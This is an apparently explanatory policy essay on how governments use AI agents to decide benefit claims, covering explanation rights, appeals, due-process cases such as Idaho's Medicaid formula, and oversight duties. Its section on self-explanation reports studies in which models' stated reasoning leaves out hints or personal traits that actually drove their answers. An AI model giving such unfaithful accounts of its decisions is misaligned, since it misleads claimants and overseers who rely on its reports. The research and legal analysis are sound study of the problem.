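A more serious problem is that a counterfactual explanation assumes the other facts are correct. The city could truthfully tell Hallam that she would have received housing benefit if her income had been 101 lower, because 1,799 is under the limit. That would lead her to look for ways to earn less, when the mistake was counting the loan as income.

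Agents make this harder in practice because their behaviour varies. A different result on a second run might come from the changed fact or from chance, so the city would need to run both versions many times. The city should also not leave the job to the agent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models cannot reliably write minimal counterfactual explanations of their own decisions.

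### Can a model explain itself?

It would be easier to ask the agent for its reasons, or to read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Either explanation can be clear and sensible without being what researchers call faithful, which means that it reflects what really produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used such hints, its reasoning mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 39 per cent.

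Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined the reasoning and final answers of 12 models separately. Of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a misleading hint, 55.4 per cent had words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In another 11.8 per cent, neither contained such words. Young searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, and some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, an agency that keeps only the final answer is probably discarding useful evidence.

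In an experiment closer to the work of a benefits office, Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models invented or adapted files on job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students, changing one trait at a time. Traits that the models rarely or never cited as reasons changed approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same debts. An applicant who read only the rejection would have found nothing wrong with it. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

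Other research is more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. For example, if an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 79 with them, errors fall from 30 to 21, a reduction of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

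But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair criticism of the hint tests, but a claimant still cannot challenge the factor that decided her case if the explanation leaves it out.

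These experiments used models that are now old, but newer ones may be harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said the reasoning of some of their latest models is harder to monitor, and that none of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can explain the same case differently on different runs. Reasoning that Hallam's city saved in April would therefore be better evidence of why the agent omitted the letter than an explanation the agent wrote in June, though neither could prove the cause.

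### What the law entitles people to know

If Hallam lived in the European Union, she could ask for a copy of the personal data the city holds about her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The copy should include the facts about her in the agent's summary, so she could compare them with what she sent. It might not include everything in the file, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, under an earlier law, that an official's legal analysis was not itself personal data.

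The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind that its Article 22 restricts. The court explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

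This right may not help Hallam, because an official signed her refusal. The city could argue that the decision was not automated, although a court might look at how much Osei really contributed.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals better with decisions like hers. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI, even if a human made them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system provides the explanation, so Hallam would not have to pursue the vendor.

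Article 86 has gaps too. The Act does not treat a system as high-risk if it only does certain preparatory work and does not profile people. A city could argue that this exception covers an agent that summarises letters, though its case would be weaker if the agent also assessed the claimant's reliability or recommended a refusal. The article also does not expressly entitle her to the agent's log or a list of the pages it read. The city might tell her that an agent summarised her documents and that her income was too high, and she still would not know about the missing letter.

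The United States has no general equivalent of these rights. The IRS's Taxpayer Bill of Rights does give taxpayers the right to have the documents they provide considered promptly and fairly. Contestability leaves open whether this right covers identity checks. If it does, a taxpayer would still need to know which documents reached the employee to tell whether the IRS had respected the right.

### Trade secrets and cheating

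Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a model whose workings were public. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant could not see how a company had calculated his risk score because the company treated its method as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that exempt trade secrets from disclosure in every case.

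Much of what Hallam needs is not a trade secret. A list of the pages the agent read reveals nothing about how the vendor built its model. A city can avoid most disputes by writing into the contract that it may keep this information and give it to claimants.

The danger of cheating deserves more weight. FedScoop cites a GAO estimate that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. If the IRS published exactly which anomalies its models flag, fraudsters would avoid them. The agency can reasonably keep those details from the public while showing them to auditors.

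Someone whom the IRS has asked for documents knows that it is checking her return. Confirming which of her documents it considered gives a fraudster much less help, although a forger might learn which forgeries the agency accepted. The agency could reduce that risk by confirming what it read without explaining how it detects forgeries.

Agencies sometimes take secrecy too far. According to Biometric Update, the IRS dropped its requirement to acknowledge taxpayers' reports of identity theft in November 2024. It also doesn't have to send an acknowledgment when it suspects a theft itself. The agency fears that it could send personal details to the thief. The inspector general replied that the IRS had not shown why this risk justified telling taxpayers nothing until it closed their cases, which could take nearly two years. A letter with no personal details beyond a name and address would avoid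 most of the risk.

### What an agent's record must preserve

An agent's record should let someone who was not there reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. In Hallam's case it would need to contain the following:

| What the city keeps | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Everything she sent, as it arrived | 41 pages, including her brother's letter |
| Which pages the agent read, and which it used | It skipped the letter |
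| Searches, register entries and messages, with dates | It never asked her about the 400 |
| The model version and its instructions | The vendor had changed the model two weeks earlier |
| The summary and any reasoning the model wrote | An undeclared deposit, with no mention of a loan |
| What Osei opened and what he changed | He read the summary and changed nothing |
| The final reason and the rule behind it | An income of 1,900, over the limit of 1,800 |

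The city must save the register entries as they stood on the day of the decision, because someone may correct them later. It must also record which version of the model it used, since the vendor may have replaced the model by the time of an appeal.

The page list could have prevented the mistake. Software could compare the 41 pages received with the 40 that the agent read, and hold the file until a person had opened the unread page. That would not catch a page that the agent read but then ignored, so Osei's screen should also list every document that the summary did not use. Links from each sentence of the summary to its source help, but they only let him check what the agent included.

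These records contain bank statements and family letters, so the city should limit who can open them and log each time someone does. It should keep them for at least as long as it can demand money back from a claimant. Otherwise claimants may have to prove their case from old payslips, as Robodebt's victims did.

Hallam should get the page list with the refusal. If she had to ask for it, she would first need to suspect that something was missing, and her letter gives her no reason to.

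## Can people get a wrong decision changed?

Suppose the city does send Hallam the page list with her refusal. She sees that nobody used her brother's letter, so she knows what went wrong and can prove it. She still has to get the decision changed, and her challenge could fail at any of several stages.

An appeal starts with a notice that tells the claimant the city has refused her claim and how to appeal. A claimant whose file an agent has marked "incomplete" may never receive one. If she does receive a notice, she needs grounds that the appeal body accepts. A missing letter is a good ground if a tribunal can reconsider the facts, but not if it can only review whether the city followed its own procedure. If she has 30 days to appeal and spends 20 of them trying to reach someone by phone, she may miss the deadline.

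Hallam has evidence of the error, but she would not have it if the error were inside a risk score. The reviewer must read the original pages, not just the agent's summary, and have the power to change the result. The remedy must also compensate for the loss, but Hallam's left out her 250 in late fees. Her appeal also does not oblige the city to look for the other households whose letters the agent skipped.

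### Few people appeal

Suppose the vendor's April update led the city to wrongly refuse 1,000 households. If 8 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those win, the city corrects 64 decisions and the other 936 stand. If each household is owed 600 a month, the city withholds a total of 561,600 a month from the households whose refusals stand.

Better hearings would hardly change this, because even if every household that appealed won, the city would correct only 80 decisions. If twice as many appealed and the success rate stayed the same, it would correct 128. But if the city reopened every file in which the agent had skipped a page, it could reach nearly all 1,000 households, including those that never complained.

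The invented rates are close to real ones in American health insurance. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals therefore changed about 96 of every 1,000 refusals. In the marketplaces where Americans buy their own insurance, people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed fewer than half of the refusals they reconsidered.

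Many of those refusals were probably correct, unlike the 1,000 in the example. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so nobody can assume that 80 per cent of the rest would have won. Still, a low number of appeals is weak evidence that an agency makes good decisions.

People are even less likely to appeal if they do not know that AI was involved. In 2024 the US government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and to offer an opt-out, human review and an appeal. The replacement memorandum of April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its framework states that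 it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never got the notice could not use the framework to demand one.

### How much process does the state owe?

The US Constitution does give people something to invoke. The government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, and a benefit that someone already receives generally counts as property. How much process the government owes depends on three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

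- how much the person could lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and effort

Suppose Elena Ward has multiple sclerosis, and her state pays for 40 hours of home care a week. After her yearly assessment, software cuts this to 28 hours. The only reason given in the letter is that her needs have changed. In fact, the assessor ticked "needs supervision" for eating instead of "needs full support".

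Ward could lose a great deal because she cannot eat or wash without help. The risk of a mistake is substantial, since one wrong tick removed 12 hours. A letter listing every answer that had changed since last year would let her find the error in minutes. The software already holds those answers, so the list would cost almost nothing. A court would very likely require such a letter.

Keeping Ward at 40 hours until a hearing would cost the state more. If the hearing took place after eight weeks and care cost 25 an hour, the state would spend an extra 2,400, which it might not get back if the cut turned out to be right. The Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before a hearing, partly because he could receive back pay if he won. But back pay cannot replace meals that Ward missed in March. Her case is closer to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in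 which the Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments to people who might have nothing else to live on. Under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, services already continue in many such cases, but only if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. That can be as little as ten days after the state sends the letter.

### Idaho's formula

A case similar to Ward's happened in Idaho, where about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities received Medicaid support to live at home or in the community. In 2011, many found that the state had cut their budgets. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked how the state had calculated the new figures. According to his account in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), officials answered that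 the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU sued, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

The formula was a spreadsheet in which an assessor entered answers about matters such as feeding and toileting, and the software added or subtracted a sum for each. One woman started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of where she lived. The state had begun with 3,512 people's records, but so many contained errors or gaps that it used 733 to build the formula.

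In 2016 the judge ruled on the whole system in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Officials had once reconsidered disputed budgets by hand and raised 62 per cent of them, but the state had abolished that step. What remained failed at almost every stage:

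| Stage | What people in Idaho faced |
|---|---|
| Notice | A lower figure without an adequate reason |
| Grounds | An increase only if "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined |
| Deadline | 28 days to appeal |
| Evidence | A scoring booklet they could look at but not copy or use at the hearing |
| Reviewer | A hearing officer who could send the case back but not change the budget |
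| Remedy | Their old budgets, restored under a court order |
| Correction for everyone | A new formula, still missing in 2025 |

Many of these people also could not appeal alone. A service coordinator testified that preparing a case took hours and that most of her clients could not read the notice. In total, 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. When lawyers asked a programme manager what the department did to make sure that such a person's appeal got filed, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

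The judge used the *Mathews* factors to decide the dispute over the booklet, whose publisher feared losing sales if copies circulated. He found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's concern, especially since a court could limit who saw the pages. He also held that the formula's unreliability was enough by itself to violate due process. He ordered the state to plan for regular tests, define "health and safety" and find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut.

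People in the programme got protection fairly quickly, but the state has struggled to replace the formula. It settled the case and aimed to have a new system by 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The state chose another assessment, but its publisher would not let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge found in 2023 that withholding the manual even from people who were appealing "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to start again.

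The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). The judge called it a close decision because officials had made serious efforts, and added that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". In November 2025, almost 14 years after the lawsuit began, the ACLU of Idaho reported on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the state still had no fair new system.

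### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with the state average. Unlike the state of Idaho, the district could not read the formula it used, because SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district named low scores as a reason not to renew a contract and set a target for limiting how many low-scoring teachers it kept.

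When the teachers' union sued, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss its claim that teachers had no fair chance to dispute their scores (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). The school district did not check the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the code. If a teacher did find a mistake, the school district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change other people's scores.

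Rather than order SAS to reveal its method, the court suggested that a public body should give up a policy that depends on a secret it cannot share with the people it dismisses. The court rejected the union's broader claims, including that the scores were too irrational a measure of teaching for the district to use. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor able and willing to meet the court's standard.

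Neither case required the court to decide whether an algorithm was better than human judgment. The teachers lost the argument about the quality of the measure but won on procedure, which is encouraging for claimants who cannot afford a statistician.

### Building in the right to object

Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) anticipated much of this. She argued that when programmers translate rules into code, they can change policy without anyone consulting the public or hearing a case. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software for public benefits. Her proposed remedies included an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, public access to the code, and a requirement that hearing officers explain how much they relied on the computer. She also thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

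Citron would also have courts applying *Mathews* weigh the cost of an expert examination of software against the protection it can give everyone the software affects. The examination looks too expensive when a judge weighs it against one person's benefit. Eppink put the cost of testing Idaho's formula at about $50,000, or $12.50 for each person in the programme.

Constitutional due process applies mainly to the state. In "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban propose a broader American right to challenge significant AI decisions, modelled on due process and used alongside audits and other checks on whole systems. Lawmakers could write this right as a precise rule, for example that a city must reopen a file within 14 days if a claimant names a document it ignored. Or they could set a general standard, such as a "fair opportunity" to object, which fits unusual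 cases but leaves room for argument. They would also have to decide whether to guarantee only a procedure or also the grounds on which a person wins, since a right to review does little to help if the reviewer may confirm a decision based on false data.

The appeal figures support the objection that individual rights leave victims to challenge wrong decisions themselves, which is a good reason not to rely on those rights alone. But an audit that samples 50 files will probably miss Hallam's, and she should not have to wait for the city to find her case by chance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people may also need a way to object before they will accept even an accurate system, and calls for remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual result.

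### What Europe and Britain allow

People in the European Union already have a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In these cases, the person should normally be able to give their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

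In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by having a person sign the result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score to her, and the agency could claim it had made no decision.

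Hallam could apply the same reasoning to Osei, who accepted the agent's summary without opening her pages. She might not succeed, because the court was considering a probability score from a separate company, whereas Osei could have checked the summary. Her case would be stronger if the city's records showed that Osei and his colleagues almost never departed from the agent's recommendations.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims but perhaps not a housing claim based on income. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers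 can make regulations about what that means.

The British approach makes it easier for an agency to pay a clear claim at once, which helps the claimant. But it has a serious weakness for refusals, because it relies more than the European rule on people objecting afterwards, and most people do not object. The European rule requires an organisation to have a permitted reason before it automates the decision.

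### When courts presume that the computer is right

Someone who does object may have to prove that the computer was wrong. Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

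English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and criminal courts have since presumed that a computer worked unless there is evidence that it did not. Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, after being convicted of stealing £74,000 that the Post Office's computer system, Horizon, showed as missing. To rebut the presumption, she needed records of the system's faults. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held those records, and her lawyers did not get the ones they needed.

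In 2019, a joint action by 555 claimants established in the High Court that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds of others by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The presumption was still in force when that consultation closed in April.

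Some presumption that computers work is practical, because without one a prosecutor might need an expert to show that a till or a phone company's billing system worked, even if nobody had reason to doubt it. But the person who doubts the system often has no access to it. A fairer rule would require whoever relies on the software to disclose its known faults, recent changes and test results before the other side has to prove anything. If Hallam's city had told a tribunal that its log showed no letter, she would have needed to know that the vendor had changed the model two weeks earlier.

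### How institutions respond

Horizon's victims needed a group, money and many years. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 43 public disputes over AI, including those in Idaho and Houston. The study drew its cases from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, and included only those in which identifiable people made demands of an identifiable organisation.

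By the study's coding, affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 disputes but acted alone in only two. In one of those two, a passenger won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him about fares. The other 24 disputes also involved campaign groups, professional bodies or regulators. Some of the 43 disputes, such as employees' protests against military contracts, did not centre on an individual victim.

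Pi and colleagues sort the institutions' responses into six types. Some organisations denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Others denied the harm, disputed people's right to challenge them, defended the algorithm as the better choice or kept information secret. Still others conceded slowly or in part. Arkansas, for example, provided back pay to people whose home care an algorithm had cut but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

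Organisations abandoned the disputed system or practice in 16 cases, and people received compensation or had their position restored in seven. Either outcome can therefore happen without the other, and an organisation can repair the harm to one person while keeping the system.

Disputes ended quickly when the harm was plain, it was clear who had caused it, and the institution had another way to make the decision. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of British school leavers' A-level grades. The government reversed the downgrades within days because it could use teachers' assessments instead.

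The researchers needed public records, so these cases are not typical of all disputes. They would have missed someone who complained once, received a standard letter and gave up. The study is therefore better evidence of what institutions do under pressure than of how often people succeed.

### When AI writes the appeal

AI could help many of the people who now give up. A 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly said an agent could have written and filed an appeal over the author's council tax band for about 12p. An agent could also explain a notice, track the deadline and list the documents Hallam needs. For people like those in Idaho who could not read their letters, this help might matter more than any new legal right, though some would still need a person to act for them.

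Agencies would then have to answer the appeals. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to AI. The surges consisted of more requests, longer requests or both. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

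The study does not establish that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers counted only cases where someone had already blamed AI. They describe the effects as moderate so far.

A rise in appeals is not necessarily a problem, because it can lead the city to correct more wrong decisions. Suppose Hallam's city wrongly refuses 1,000 households and correctly refuses another 9,000. Without AI, 8 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second appeal, for a total of 260 appeals. With AI, the shares rise to 40 and 20 per cent, and the city receives 2,200 appeals. If 80 per cent of the wrongly refused households that appeal still win, the city corrects 320 decisions instead of 64. At three hours an appeal, the work grows from 780 hours to 6,600, or about 23 extra hours for each additional correction. That is a lot of staff time, but each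 correction gives a household the 600 a month it is owed.

If the city hires nobody, all 2,200 households wait longer, including those that would have appealed anyway. Governments may then add fees, caps or in-person appointments because these are quick to introduce. They had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to usually work but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A fee of 50 might stop Hallam, who is already behind with her rent, but not a company that files claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds. In the Netherlands, a narrower reform stopped such companies from collecting certain fees but left people free to object to property valuations.

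The researchers would rather have governments prepare by finding out which services are most exposed and by using digital identity checks to limit repeated claims from one person. These checks would not shorten a 4,000-page submission, and the city would need another route for people without a digital identity. A short form where people state which fact is wrong and which document proves it would help keep submissions short, and Hallam could complete it in two lines.

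The city should also track the success rate as appeals increase. If it falls sharply, AI is probably leading to many weak appeals, and a quick first check by an official would save time. If most appeals still succeed, the city's mistakes had gone unnoticed because appealing was difficult. The city could then reduce appeals by grouping the successful ones by cause and reopening every similar file before those households have to ask.

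## Can legislatures, auditors and voters control a government that uses AI agents?

If those files were reopened, Hallam's city would pay the households it owes. The city council would still have to decide whether to keep the agent and what to let it do next year. To decide sensibly, the council needs to know how the agent has been handling claims.

### From the ballot to Hallam's letter

Voters elect a legislature, which passes laws and approves budgets. Ministers carry out those laws through officials, who decide individual cases. Officials answer to ministers, ministers answer to the legislature, and the legislature answers to voters. Auditors tell the legislature what it would otherwise miss. In Hallam's city, the council acts as the legislature and the head of the housing department does the minister's job.

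The council set the income limit at 1,800 and decided that loans are not income. It did not decide that a claim should be closed if the claimant doesn't answer an email within seven days. That rule might come from an official's instructions to the agent, the vendor's default settings or the agent itself. If it leads the city to close 500 valid claims worth 600 a month each, the city spends 300,000 less a month. A councillor who wanted to save that much by cutting the benefit would have to propose the cut in public and win a vote.

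Officials have always filled gaps in the law, and no council could vote on every deadline. But councillors can question a choice only if they know someone made it. Software can hide choices in a score threshold, a model update or a form, as with the eCAT program for disability claims. So can a contract, such as the Los Angeles agreement that allows tests of an AI clerk in criminal cases. The city could publish every setting that affects who gets the benefit and ask the council to approve the most important ones.

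### When AI writes the rules

American federal agencies make rules as well as decisions, because Congress often passes broad laws and leaves the details to them. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important problem or cannot justify its choice.

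In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and said, "We want good enough." In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to correct drafts.

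Other agencies use AI for different parts of rulemaking. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses public comments with generative AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. But National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that adoption at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was still mostly aspirational in April.

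A draft rule binds nobody until an official adopts it, and an expert who rewrites a poor draft still decides what the rule says. Public comments are harder to protect. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a rule about train brakes. Most send the same campaign letter, but three engineers warn that the proposed safety test fails in freezing weather. A tool that summarises the most common views could omit the engineers' warning, just as the agent left out the letter from Hallam's brother. If the agency published the summary before finalising the rule, the engineers could point out the omission.

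Skerry (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, would allow it for tasks such as reviewing research or finding weaknesses in a draft, as long as officials can check the output. Ascher's position seems more sensible, since an agency that refused all such help might read 10,000 public comments on a proposed rule less carefully.

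A court has already dealt with a case in which people used AI to make policy outside the chain of authority. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI". Ascher reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum for wanting to create an "inclusive" experience.

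Congress had given authority over these grants to a Senate-confirmed chairperson, advised by a council of private citizens. In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the DOGE staff had made the decisive choices without any legal authority (McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). She also found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted its decisions, but she held that the government had adopted those answers as its own.

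The DOGE staff would have lacked authority even if they had read every application themselves. ChatGPT made the work faster by letting two people sort hundreds of grants without the endowment's experts. The court took 13 months to correct the staff.

### Duties on public bodies

The United States, the European Union and Canada have each written duties for public bodies that use AI.

| | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
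|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test, assess impact, monitor, train staff, oversee, offer appeals | Assign competent overseers, keep logs, assess effects on rights, inform people | Publish an impact assessment, give notice and reasons, test, offer recourse |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; compliance deadline passed on 3 April | Most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | In force |
| Who checks | The agency's chief AI officer and the White House budget office | National market surveillance authorities | The department itself and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
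| After a breach | The agency must stop using the system | Corrective orders; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined | Whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate |

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued by the White House budget director, applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. AI used to decide claims for critical benefits counts as high-impact unless an agency official concludes in writing that a particular use is not.

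A chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, and this exemption might cover the IRS agent that "builds a case". The same officer has to both promote and police the agency's use of AI. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue the agency for skipping a test.

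Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends partly on how agencies interpret "principal basis". ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to screen résumés is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) reports that the office thought agencies had been "overly cautious" but still told them to validate such tools regularly. The review condition is reasonable in principle, but Osei would have failed it because he read only the summary. An agency that wrongly assumed its officials read the full record would exempt the system and lose the safeguards that might reveal the mistake.

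The EU's postponement to December 2027 took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that public bodies must already support AI literacy among their staff, and that national authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026. But those authorities can act only once their governments have set them up. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some older systems comply.

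Canada's directive covers even systems that only assist an official, so it would apply to an agent like Hallam's if a federal department used one. A questionnaire sorts each system into one of four impact levels, and a human must make the final decision at the top two.

In the United States and Canada, the executive sets these duties and can change them without a vote in the legislature. The US executive did this in 2025, when it dropped the duty to notify people. The EU's duties are law, so changing them requires a legislative vote, but legislators have voted to postpone them.

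### What auditors found

Many US federal agencies were not ready for the April deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. The State Department's inventory named no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

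Some agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and EPA did it for a records system. They may have been right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But agencies decide whether the strict rules apply to systems they themselves want to keep. The IRS policy on AI at least lets the agency's senior AI adviser overrule a programme that claims an exemption.

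The Treasury's inspector general looked beyond the labels and asked for evidence, which was missing for four of the five IRS cases in the September 2026 report. According to FedScoop, IRS managers replied that staff had checked the data but had not prioritized recording the checks. The finding therefore does not prove that the IRS failed to test, and five cases are weak evidence about the other systems. But without records, an auditor cannot tell whether anyone ran the tests, and Congress has to rely on the auditor.

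The memorandum requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards. The IRS instead kept using systems whose impact assessments were incomplete and agreed to finish the assessments by November. Switching off a useful fraud filter because its assessment was incomplete might have done more harm than good, but agencies have little reason to meet a deadline if they can always keep using a system by promising to complete the work later.

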